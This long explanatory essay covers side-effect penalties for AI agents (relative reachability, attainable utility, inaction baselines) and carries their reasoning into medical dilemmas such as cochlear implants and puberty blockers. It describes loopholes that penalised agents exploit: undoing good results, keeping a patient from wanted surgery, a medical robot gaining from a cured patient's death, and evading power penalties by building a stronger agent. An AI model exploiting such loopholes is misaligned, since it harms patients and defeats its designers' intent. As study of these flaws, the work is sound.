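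A care robot with the same baseline would be dangerous in a clinic. Sterilisation can put states out of reach, so the robot could lower its penalty by keeping a woman away from the operating theatre, however certain she was that she wanted the operation.

### The rescued vase: when the baseline is inaction

To avoid interference, a designer can compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

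In the Vase world, however, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent may be penalized for it at every later step. The best plan is then to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. This behavior, in which the agent undoes the good result of its own action to return to the baseline, is called offsetting.

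Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which avoids both problems. The agent compares the result of each action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step only, so it is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, and putting it back would bring a new penalty.

On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the break counts as something that would have happened anyway. Both groups therefore have the agent simulate and compare two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. They call these simulations inaction rollouts.

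### Which combinations passed

Krakovna and colleagues ran all the combinations in the three worlds. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state and updates it after every move. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration fading out over the first 9,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. Scores are scaled so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour that the world is meant to expose.

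| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, discounted | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
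| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Unreachability with the starting state as baseline passes Sushi only by accident. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and has no effect on behaviour. The undiscounted version of relative reachability avoids offsetting for a better reason. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so if only irreversible losses count, it incurs no penalty to offset. The measure no longer avoids offsetting if it also counts gains or the time it takes to get back.

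Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with five worlds, one of which had an off switch. Of the seven agents in their main comparison, only the full attainable-utility agent behaved well in all five. It used a stepwise inaction baseline, penalized gains as well as losses, and had a model for simulating delayed effects. Relative reachability, with discounting and the plain inaction baseline, failed in two. They expect that relative reachability would also have passed all five with their baseline and their penalty on gains, so the results are better evidence about those choices than about whether to count states or goals.

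These are proofs of concept in tiny worlds. The agents of Krakovna and colleagues also had two advantages that would be hard to provide elsewhere. They had a perfect model of what happens when they do nothing, and the researchers set $\beta$ separately for each penalty in each world, picking the value that gave the best behaviour according to a score the agent never saw. This requires already knowing what the best behaviour is.

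### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) concede in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that both measures were somewhat ad hoc. Their replacement starts from one reason side effects matter, which is that we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. So the agent receives an extra reward for remaining able to carry out a future task, chosen at random from all possible tasks. In the simplest version, a task is to reach some state, and every state is equally likely to be chosen.

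On its own, this extra reward again leads the agent to take the sushi, since a future task might involve sushi. The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set off for the same goal, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it. If our agent needs $n$ steps and the idle one needs $n'$, the reward is $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$. This is never more than $\gamma^{n'}$, which our agent would get if it had also done nothing. So if there is no current task, no policy does better than inaction, and the agent has no reason to interfere.

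In a world without chance events, the new reward leads to the same behaviour as relative reachability. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a state is three steps away for the idle agent and five for our agent. The reward is $0.9^5$, about 0.59, and the relative-reachability penalty is $0.9^3 - 0.9^5$, about 0.14. They always add up to $0.9^3$, which our agent cannot change, so maximising the reward is the same as minimising the penalty.

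The proof doesn't extend to a world with chance events. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a one in ten chance of knocking over the vase. The agent should not stop the person if they are going to knock it over, and should not break the vase if they aren't. To do both, the agent would have to know which case it was in, and Krakovna and colleagues do not see how to arrange that outside a simulation.

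They also return to the plain inaction baseline, although the 2019 revision of their earlier paper recommended the stepwise one. Suppose the agent must open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the simulated future contains a broken vase. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. Under the plain inaction baseline, nobody ever opened the door and the vase is intact, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

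Closing the door is a welcome kind of offsetting. Similarly, we want a surgeon who has removed an inflamed appendix to close the incision, but not to put the appendix back. Whether an effect should be undone depends on whether it was part of the purpose, and neither baseline contains that information. The 2020 paper proposes including it in the reward for the task. If the agent earns reward for every moment the vase is whole, and not just for lifting it off the belt, it loses reward by putting the vase back.

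The approach worked in the simpler experiments but scaled badly. With a table of exact values and the inaction baseline, the agent made no errors in Sushi, Box, a simpler vase world, or a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the values still caused about one side effect per episode in this larger puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

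### When doing nothing is not safe

All versions of the inaction baseline assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard. Krakovna and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats does no damage compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalised for it. A better standard would be "keep following the road", but someone who knows what driving is for has to supply it. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of these proposals, Naiff and Goel generalise the point to any task in which a sudden interruption is harmful.

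Surgery is such a task, because doing nothing halfway through an operation means that the patient bleeds to death. A stepwise comparison would not penalize a surgical robot for carelessly cutting a nerve, because a patient who bled to death would lose the use of that nerve too. In many medical decisions, waiting itself changes a life permanently, so inaction isn't neutral even before surgery begins.

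Naiff and Goel raise the further problem that reachability and attainable utility both measure only what the agent can still bring about. A very capable agent can do enormous damage and still be able to reach almost any state, because it could in principle repair the damage. The penalty would then be small even if the agent never repairs anything. A robot with its own operating theatre, for example, could receive only a small penalty for closing a woman's fallopian tubes, since it could rejoin them, even if she can't pay for the operation and remains sterile.

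Penalising an agent for gaining power leaves a loophole. The review cites the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent can build a second, more powerful agent to do the work, while the first agent's abilities stay the same. A measure based directly on features of the world, such as who is alive and who can walk, would not have this loophole, but somebody would have to choose the features.

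### From simulated rooms to software

These measures have mostly been used in small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, a 2025 position paper, still describes them as limited to relatively simple environments.

 

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is one exception in theory. It adds an attainable-utility term to the design of an agent that accepts correction. The term ranks strictly above the agent's ordinary task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a lower score on the term. This is close to the kind of ban that the omelette example was meant to rule out.

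Most of the recent work concerns language models that act through software tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Nobody can list all the states of the internet, so researchers classify the actions instead. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts them into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, leave nothing to undo. Others, such as renaming a file, can be reversed exactly. A third class can't be reversed but can be compensated for at a cost, and the fourth can't even be compensated for. The paper argues that only better tools, such as a booking system that accepts cancellations, can lower these costs, and that a cleverer model can't. IVF after sterilisation would belong in the third class, since it can give a woman a child without reopening her fallopian tubes.

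*POLAR* (2026) calculates a graded score for how reversible an action is, using a formal map of dependencies in the software. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) names relative reachability as a forerunner, but relies on a shared register of tools, each with a declared class. Both require people to specify in advance what counts as undoing something. This is probably sensible, but it gives up the hope of a penalty that works without anyone specifying what matters.

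There is also some evidence that such penalties make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success of the agents who had asked for help fell by the same amount. Telling the agents which of their earlier edits had broken something seemed to work better, because they could keep helping but in safer ways.

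### A patient with four states

Relative reachability is precise enough to apply to a person. Suppose a patient can be well (H), medicated (M), dead (D) or lesioned (L), meaning he has lasting brain damage. He can move between H and M by starting or stopping the drug. He can move to L from either H or M, and to D from any state. Nobody recovers from L or D. Let the baseline be H and $\gamma_r$ be 1.

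Being medicated scores 0 on both measures, because the patient can stop. Unreachability gives both L and D a score of 1, since he can't get back to H from either. A doctor who relied on unreachability would have no reason to prefer a lesion to a death. Relative reachability does better because it gives a lesion 2/4, for putting H and M out of reach, and death 3/4, for putting L out of reach too.

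Suppose a rehabilitation specialist draws up the list. She knows that people live with such lesions in very different ways, so she replaces L with ten states, each of which the patient can reach from the others. There are now 13 states, and a lesion still rules out only H and M, so it scores 2/13. If a sports doctor instead divides H into ten kinds of good health, the same lesion in the same patient rules out all ten and M, and scores 11/13. Death scores 12/13 on both lists.

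Death ranks worse than a lesion on all three lists because a patient with a lesion can reach everything that a dead one can. But doctors often have to weigh a harm that is certain against the risk of a greater one. Suppose an operation would certainly leave a lesion but would remove a risk of death from a patient who is otherwise well. Under the average penalty, operating is better only if the risk of death is higher than the lesion's score divided by death's score.

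| List of states | Lesion | Death | Operate if the risk of death exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 2/4 | 3/4 | 67% |
| "Lesioned" divided into ten | 2/13 | 12/13 | 17% |
| "Well" divided into ten | 11/13 | 12/13 | 92% |

With a 50% risk of death, the specialist's list favours the operation and the other two lists oppose it.

Dividing states more finely can even reverse the order of two harms when neither leaves strictly more options than the other. Suppose there are four states: sight and hearing, hearing only, sight only, and neither. If nobody can regain a lost sense, going blind and going deaf each put two of the four out of reach. If we divide "hearing only" into ten states, deafness scores 11/13 and blindness 2/13. If we divide "sight only" instead, the scores swap. It would be absurd to rank the two losses by how many kinds of blind or deaf life someone has distinguished.

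Krakovna and colleagues recognize that we care about some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent might learn from human feedback. This would fix the example, because if "lesioned" has a weight of one quarter however many parts it has, and so do the other three, the scores return to 2/4 and 3/4. But someone would have to justify those weights. They also suggest giving partial credit for reaching a state similar to the lost one, which would help with trivial differences such as hair length, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar. The measure cannot supply these judgements, which are the same ones a woman makes when she decides how bad unwanted sterility would be.

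The baseline matters for the patient as well. Suppose he has an infection that would have killed him, and a medical robot earns a reward for curing him. Under the plain inaction baseline he would be dead, so the penalty compares H with D. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it is 3/4 at every step for which he stays well, because H, M and L are all open to him when the baseline has them closed. If it counts only losses but discounts for time, with $\gamma_r$ at 0.99, it is 0.0025, because death is one step further away than it would have been. In either case the penalty is lower if he dies after all, so once the robot has its reward for the cure, it has an incentive to cause his death. Only the undiscounted version that ignores gains avoids this incentive.

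The stepwise baseline would protect the patient after the cure, but it would also fail to penalize the robot for cutting the nerve during the operation. The alternative is to reward the robot for every day the patient is alive, as the 2020 paper does for the vase. This should work if the reward is large enough, but it requires the designer to specify that it is good for the patient to be alive, and the penalty was supposed to protect him without that.

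## Hearing implants and puberty blockers: when waiting is irreversible too

Doing nothing never counts as damage under an inaction baseline, which makes the baseline a poor guide for the parents of a deaf baby. Suppose they put off a cochlear implant until their daughter is old enough to decide for herself. She can still have the operation at sixteen, but she will probably never benefit from it as much as she could have at age one.

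A cochlear implant is an electronic hearing device with a processor behind the ear that converts sound into electrical pulses. Electrodes surgically placed in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, carry the pulses to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged cells that would normally stimulate the nerve. The implant provides coarser hearing than ordinary hearing, but many deaf children learn to talk and follow speech with it.

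### Why the age matters

The brain needs sound to learn to use it. According to *Cochlear Implantation in Infants*, new connections in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, form fastest at around two to four years old and more slowly after that. Without sound, this development stalls, and hearing sound later doesn't fully make up for the loss. Scientists call such a stage a sensitive period.

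Experiments on cats that are deaf from birth give the most direct evidence, since researchers can decide when each animal gets its implant. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* reviews this work. If a cat gets an implant before it is three months old, the electrical activity of its auditory cortex becomes comparable to a hearing cat's after five months of stimulation. Cats that get implants later recover less.

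*Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation* puts the period of greatest adaptability at about 3.5 years, with a marked decline after seven. *Cortical imbalance following delayed restoration of bilateral hearing in deaf adolescents* gives a range of 3.5 to 5 years without sound. The window seems to close gradually. A late implant still brings sound, but the brain may use it differently. In the McGurk test, a child watches a mouth form one syllable while a loudspeaker plays another. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century* reports that hearing children tend to rely on the sound, while children with late implants tend to rely on the lips. Some children with early implants blend sight and sound as strongly as hearing children do.

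### How much earlier implants help

The best-known American study of age at implantation, published by John Niparko and colleagues in 2010, followed 188 children who had received implants before the age of five at six centres, and tested their spoken language for three years. The children's comprehension grew by about 10.4 points a year on average, and about 1.1 points a year faster for each year earlier that a child had received the implant. If that effect is linear, a delay from one year old to four slows a child's progress by about 3.3 points a year, or roughly a third of the average. Age is far from the only thing that matters, though. *Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners* notes that these children's scores ranged from the floor of the tests to the ceiling.

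Surgeons now often operate in the first year of life. Karltorp and colleagues, whose study is described in *Predictors of Rehabilitation Outcomes*, compared children who had implants at 5 to 11 months with children who had them at 12 to 29 months. The earlier group reached age-appropriate comprehension sooner and developed better vocabularies. A long-term Australian study, cited in *Safety and Early Outcomes of Cochlear Implantation of Nucleus Devices in Infants*, also found that earlier treatment narrows the gap with hearing children, though it doesn't always close it.

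Whether an implant has worked depends partly on what the child's scores are compared with. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants* reports on 278 children in Chicago, Melbourne and Hong Kong. In Chicago, the average score of English-learning children rose from 75 before the implant to 292 three years after it. In Melbourne, researchers used tests that compare each child with others of the same age, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. There the average rose from 74 to 85 over two years and then fell to 70 in the third. The Melbourne children may well have still been learning that year, but more slowly than their hearing peers, which would lower their scores even though they probably didn't forget words.

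None of these studies randomly assigned children to early or late surgery, and parents who arrange early surgery may differ in other ways. *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants* invited 109 young people who had received implants before age two and a half. Only 50 took part, and their parents were highly educated. Earlier implantation was associated with better language understanding a year later, but over half of these children had also received intensive listening and speech therapy. Even so, the cat experiments make it unlikely that family background explains the whole effect of age.

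### What the operation can destroy

Many people who qualify for an implant still have some natural hearing, often for low notes. Inserting the electrodes can damage it, and no treatment reliably brings it back. Most of the detailed figures come from adults. In *Hearing preservation in cochlear implant recipients*, 46% of adult patients had some natural hearing before surgery. Of these, 10% kept all of it, 34% lost all of it, and the rest kept some. The loss can continue after the operation. *Cochlear Implant Electrode Impedance as Potential Biomarker for Residual Hearing* found that patients' hearing without the device was worse by 13.6 decibels after three months and by 19.5 after six.

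Cochlear implant surgery doesn't always destroy a child's remaining hearing. *Long-Term Preservation of High-Frequency Hearing After Cochlear Implantation in a Child* describes a 14-year-old girl who kept most of her high-frequency hearing for five years after surgery. Within two years, her word recognition in that ear, tested in quiet, had improved by 35 percentage points. A single case doesn't establish how often hearing is preserved.

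A profoundly deaf baby has little natural hearing to lose, so she usually loses much more by waiting than by getting an implant. The choice is closer for a child who can follow some speech with hearing aids. The adults who kept some residual hearing did not understand speech any better than those who lost it, but a child who values hearing something when the device is off may still miss that hearing.

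### The other sensitive period

Children need a first language early, whether spoken or signed. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* describes the damage when a deaf child gets neither in usable form, including cognitive and social impairments that later schooling may not repair. Deaf children who sign from birth go through the same stages of language development as hearing children who speak.

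Implants don't always give a child fluent speech, and it may take years to find out. If her parents wait until then to use sign language with her, she may be past the best age for learning any first language. The option-value argument about sterilisation recommended waiting for information, but here the information may come too late to use. In *Cochlear implants and the right to language*, Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues (2012) call implants in small children without a firm first language an ongoing experiment on human subjects, because doctors have not properly assessed this risk.

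The obvious remedy is to give the child both an implant and sign language. Some specialists worry that signing will interfere with learning to speak, and the evidence is mixed. Ann Geers and colleagues reported in 2017 that over 70% of children with implants and no early exposure to signing reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those who had signed for three years or more. But parents may keep signing for longer because their child is struggling to speak. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* describes studies that suggest the opposite. In one, 66 children in programmes that used both speech and sign knew more spoken words than 81 in speech-only programmes, although only those who had received their implants before age five had this advantage.

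The results look best where the parents sign fluently. *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness* describes a study in which Davidson and colleagues compared five deaf children with implants to 20 hearing children, all of whom signed at home with deaf parents. The two groups' speech and language were indistinguishable. But the sample is very small and the families are unusual, since about 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign. In a US survey from 2009 and 2010, only 5.8% of hearing parents reported using American Sign Language, so most parents would be learning the language while trying to teach it. Early signing still seems a sensible precaution, because the harm of having no usable language is much better established than any harm from having two.

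### Deaf critics and implant advocates

Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word to refer to a community with its own language and culture, deny that deafness is a defect that needs surgery. They attribute many of its disadvantages to living in a society that doesn't sign. They object to hearing parents using an operation to decide which community a baby will grow up in. They also fear for the community itself, because if most deaf children get implants, fewer people will sign, and those whose implants fail will have fewer people to talk to. *Cochlear implants, the deaf culture, and ethics* (2002) discusses the strongest form of this objection, that implanting babies could amount to ethnocide, the destruction of a culture.

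Advocates reply that no child has a duty to keep a culture going. They also point out that a girl with an implant can learn to sign, join the Deaf community and switch the device off, whereas a woman who has been deaf since birth can't decide at thirty to become a native speaker of English. Implantation therefore seems to leave more options open.

The asymmetry is real but smaller than it looks. Someone who learns to sign at thirty doesn't become a native signer either, so a child who gets an implant and isn't taught to sign also loses an option permanently. Children who could learn both languages often learn only one. Of the 50 young people in *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants*, all but one communicated in spoken language. Parents also have to keep up years of training for the device to work well, which gives the state a practical reason not to force implants on families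 who reject them.

### The right to an open future

People on both sides appeal to what the American philosopher Joel Feinberg called the child's right to an open future. He introduced the idea in 1980 while discussing *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court exempted Amish children from a compulsory schooling law. Feinberg worried that leaving school early would make almost any life outside the Amish community unavailable to them. A child can't yet exercise an adult's right to choose a career or a religion, but her parents can violate that right in advance by leaving her nothing to choose from. Feinberg called such rights "rights in trust" because adults hold them for the child until she grows up.

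This suggests a rule, which *Is selecting better than modifying?* quotes from Feinberg: irreversible decisions should wait until the child is mature and legally able to make them. The rule protects the child's choice only if her options are still available by then, as they are with a tattoo. If a deaf baby has to wait until she can legally decide about a hearing implant, much of what it could have given her will be lost.

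There is also a more general objection, which is that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child who practises the violin for five hours a day is unlikely to become a champion gymnast, but a child who practises nothing will become neither. Feinberg himself accepted that the right holds only in some respects and left open which ones. Many of those who apply it therefore ask only for a reasonable range of important options. Someone then has to say which options are important and whether native speech counts for more than native signing, and the right itself doesn't settle that. (Counting the options runs into trouble of its own, as the case of care assistants will show.)

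Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that children have no distinctive right to an open future. He thinks any justified claims about such a right follow from the child's interests or from other, uncontroversial rights. If he is right, parents can't avoid asking what would be good for their daughter by saying they are only keeping her options open.

### Puberty blockers: what would have to reverse

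Both sides of the much angrier dispute over puberty blockers appeal to the same right. Some adolescents have gender dysphoria, distress because their body doesn't match the gender they feel themselves to be. Puberty blockers stop the pituitary gland from signalling for sex hormones, which halts puberty. Doctors may start them at the first visible signs of puberty, in some children as early as age nine.

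Jorgensen, Athéa and Masson (2024), in *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, conclude that delaying medical transition until adulthood fits the open-future principle best. Lee (2025), in *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, concludes that refusing blockers closes off more options. Puberty deepens voices, grows breasts and changes bones, and later surgery can undo only some of these changes. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that argument but reply that it assumes blockers are low-risk and reversible.

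The least disputed claim about the reversibility of puberty blockers is that puberty resumes once a patient stops the drug. In its 2017 guideline, the Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, calls suppression fully reversible in this sense. Jorgensen and colleagues accept that a pause of several months might have a negligible effect, but say nobody has proven that the years-long treatment many patients receive is reversible. Few patients provide evidence on this, because nearly all go on to take oestrogen or testosterone.

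The rest of the body may still not end up as it would have been. The same Endocrine Society guideline lists possible harm to bone, reduced fertility if sex hormones follow, and unknown effects on the brain. The Cass Review, which the paediatrician Hilary Cass completed for England's health service in 2024, likewise found that bone density suffers during treatment and that the effects on cognitive development are unknown. A 2025 review by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists lower bone density, infertility, arrested genital development and loss of breastfeeding function among the harms, according to Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors*. But that list also covers hormones and surgery, so it doesn't show which harms come from blockers alone.

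Lee cites four of the same bone studies as Jorgensen and colleagues but describes them differently. Lee writes that later hormone treatment corrects low bone density "to some or full degree". Jorgensen and colleagues write that most studies found incomplete catch-up, with two possible exceptions. Both descriptions can be true. If a girl's bone density stays level for two years, she has lost none since her first scan but has fallen behind other girls her age, whose bones are getting denser. Lee adds that low density seems to have little effect on fracture risk. Jorgensen and colleagues are more worried about fractures later in life, and point to evidence that early treatment also changes the shape of the hip.

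A blocker's effect on fertility depends on what follows it. If a patient starts at the first signs of puberty and goes straight on to hormones, eggs or sperm never mature, and Jorgensen and colleagues say such patients will be unable to have biological children. Lee treats the hormones as a separate decision, made when the patient is older, and points out that doctors can sometimes freeze eggs, sperm or tissue, though some of these methods are experimental. In the US, fewer than 5% of adolescents on blockers or hormones tried to freeze eggs or sperm. In the studies that Jorgensen and colleagues cite, between 49% and 67% of transgender adolescents said they wanted children one day, though only a minority of transgender adults said they preferred biological children.

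There is little evidence on how puberty blockers affect the brain. Jorgensen and colleagues cite one 12-year-old whose IQ score fell by ten points over 28 months of treatment, and experiments in which sheep had poorer long-term spatial memory even after treatment stopped. A single patient can't show that the drug caused the fall, and sheep are a poor guide to human adolescents, but the lack of better evidence doesn't show that the drugs are harmless.

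The last claim is that a blocker simply buys time to think, without affecting the later course of a person's life. Cass found no evidence that it buys time to think, given how many patients continue to hormones, and raised the possibility that halting puberty changes how gender identity develops. Lee's explanation is that those who continue were transgender all along and got what they needed. Dutch interviews partly fit this explanation, since every patient who went on to further treatment said they had already been certain when starting the blocker. That could mean that clinics chose their patients well, or that these patients never used the time to reconsider. Without a comparable group that didn't get the drug, nobody can tell whether Cass's explanation or Lee's is right.

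Going without puberty blockers also changes a life, though people disagree about how much harm this does. Lee cites studies that link refusal to worse mental health and suicide-related outcomes. Jorgensen and colleagues cite a review for England's health service that found little change in dysphoria or mental health on blockers. They also cite a small study of 15 adults who had been refused treatment as adolescents, 11 of whom had no regrets about not transitioning. Earlier studies found that dysphoria went away in 61% to 98% of children who had developed it early, but critics say that some of those children were merely unconventional, and today's patients are a different group, mostly adolescent girls.

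### The guidelines, the trial and the courts

Medical bodies interpret this evidence differently. Sweden's health board judges that the risks currently outweigh the likely benefits, Finland's health authority calls the treatment experimental, and the French academy of medicine urges great caution but leaves the treatment available. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health still support deciding case by case. HealthDay's *American Medical Association Says Gender Surgeries for Minors Should Wait* (2026) reports that the association now thinks surgery should generally wait until adulthood but still supports access to gender-related care.

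The documents behind these positions all have critics. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the scientists who introduced the treatment called it fully reversible without citing any evidence. Opponents of the Endocrine Society's guideline say it rests on weak studies. The society replied to Cass that her review contained no new research contradicting the guideline. Lee argues that reviews of this kind overlook studies that found benefits. He also argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to this treatment, because adolescents can tell whether their puberty has stopped, and those not given the drug may get it elsewhere. HHS first published its review without naming who wrote it, and the American Academy of Pediatrics said it misrepresented the medical consensus.

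The British PATHWAYS trial may supply some better evidence. *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people* (Sugg, 2026) reports that some participants start the drug at once and others after a year's wait. The medicines regulator raised concerns in February 2026, and the organisers paused the trial. The regulator had wanted a minimum age of 14, and the minimum is now 11, according to Evangelicals Now's *Puberty-blockers age plan blasted* (2026). The regulator's *Update on the PATHWAYS clinical trial* explains that the revised plan has clearer rules for taking participants off the drug if their bones or cognition suffer. At the end of July, the High Court in London declined to stop the trial. *Puberty blockers trial can go ahead as court throws out challenge* (Wetherill, 2026) presents this as the end of the challenge, whereas The Christian Institute's *High Court refuses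 to stop puberty blocker trial despite child safety concerns* describes it as the refusal of an emergency injunction. The trial can show the effects of a year's delay, but it is less suited to showing whether blockers lead people on to hormones, because both groups are due to receive blockers.

In the US, more than 25 states restrict such care for minors, and the Supreme Court let Tennessee's restrictions stand in 2025. New Zealand's government tried to ban new prescriptions for gender dysphoria while allowing the same drugs for other conditions. In *Professional Association for Transgender Health Aotearoa Inc v Minister of Health* (2026), the High Court of New Zealand set the ban aside. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court*, the judge accepted that some restrictions had a rational basis but found a complete ban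 disproportionate and discriminatory. Genspect, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, objects in *Genspect NZ responds to High Court judgment on puberty blocker prescribing restrictions* that the hearing did not adequately test the claims about suicide or reversibility.

### Three baselines and who may choose

Much of the disagreement in both cases comes down to the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Deaf baby | Adolescent with gender dysphoria |
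|---|---|---|
| Starting state | An implant may cost her residual hearing. Waiting costs her nothing she can do now, but it does cost her what she could still have learned. | Puberty changes the body for good. A blocker keeps its visible features closer to how they were. |
| Inaction | Waiting costs nothing, by definition. An implant counts against the surgeon if it destroys hearing. | Puberty costs nothing, by definition. A blocker counts against the doctor if it leaves bones weaker. |
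| Normal development | Without an implant she misses out on hearing and on learning to speak at the usual age. | A blocker interrupts puberty at the usual age. |

The inaction baseline is the least helpful for the deaf baby, because it treats the loss of native speech as something no one caused. The normal-development baseline corrects this. It also explains why doctors give puberty blockers to a six-year-old whose puberty has begun far too early. Doing nothing would let that puberty continue, while the drug brings the child closer to the usual timetable. In a healthy thirteen-year-old, doing nothing leads to normal development, so the same drug is a departure by either baseline.

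But "normal" can mean "usual" or "as it should be", and the argument depends on the second meaning. Hearing is usual, but a Deaf parent may reply that what matters is acquiring a language on time, and that her signing daughter is doing so. A supporter of blockers may say that a transgender boy's development goes wrong when he grows breasts, even though that is usual for his sex. An opponent may say that going through puberty is part of how anyone finds out who they are. Evidence about bones or vocabulary can't settle which of these standards is right.

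A baby can't decide whether to get a hearing implant, so someone must decide for her. Her parents have the strongest claim to make that decision, since they will raise her and have to make the implant work. But most parents of deaf babies are hearing people who know little about Deaf life. They should hear from Deaf adults before they decide, though that doesn't give the Deaf community a claim on the child.

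Adolescents can speak for themselves, and part of the dispute is how much their wishes should count. Lee thinks adolescents who have the capacity to decide should do so, and that the wishes of those who don't should guide whoever decides for them. Jorgensen and colleagues reply that adolescents may reason as well as adults but still be more impulsive and more open to pressure. They quote a Dutch clinician who doubted that most 11-year-olds could appreciate what a treatment would mean for their future. They also quote a former patient who stopped taking blockers in her late teens. She had not wanted children when she started them but later did, and she wondered whether she had been able to make that decision at the time.

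## Care assistants that preserve a person's options: which options count

People who want to keep a child's future open care about what she will be able to do, but relative reachability and attainable utility only measure what the machine can still bring about. If a care robot carries a patient everywhere until her legs are too weak to walk, these measures show no loss because the robot can still take her to the garden, even though she can no longer get there without it.

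Some researchers therefore measure the person's own control over what happens next, which they call empowerment, and build assistants that try to increase it.

### Measuring control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I(\vec{A}_T; S_T \mid s)$$

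Here $s$ is the present state, $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions by the person, and $S_T$ is the state that follows. The mutual information $I$ is how many bits an observer would learn about the later state by finding out which actions the person took. The maximum is taken over every way she might choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do, not on what she will do.

If chance plays no part, each sequence of actions leads to one state, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, because $2^3 = 8$, while someone who ends up in the same state whatever she does has 0 bits.

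A person's empowerment falls when chance affects what her actions lead to. Suppose a patient can steer her wheelchair left or right, but one time in ten it goes the other way. She can still reach both places, but her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the chair turned at random, her empowerment would be 0 bits, although she would still visit both places. A patient whose carer picks all her meals may likewise eat a hundred different dishes in a year with no control over what she eats. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give this as a reason to prefer empowerment to measures of reachability, since a state may remain accessible only because someone else brings it about.

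The designer also has to choose the horizon $T$. If a patient needs a year of physiotherapy before she can walk, walking is not among the states she can reach within a week. With a horizon of a week, an assistant could ruin her chance of walking without lowering her measured empowerment.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants from what she does. If the guess is wrong, the help may get in her way. Du and colleagues avoid guessing by adding the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

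$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how heavily empowerment counts.

They first tested this on a grid where a simulated person walks towards a goal that the assistant can't see. Heavy blocks surround the person, and only the assistant can move them. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid. The average number of steps covers only the successful trials.

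| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto the true goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistants no further evidence of their mistake. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took longer, so guessing is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

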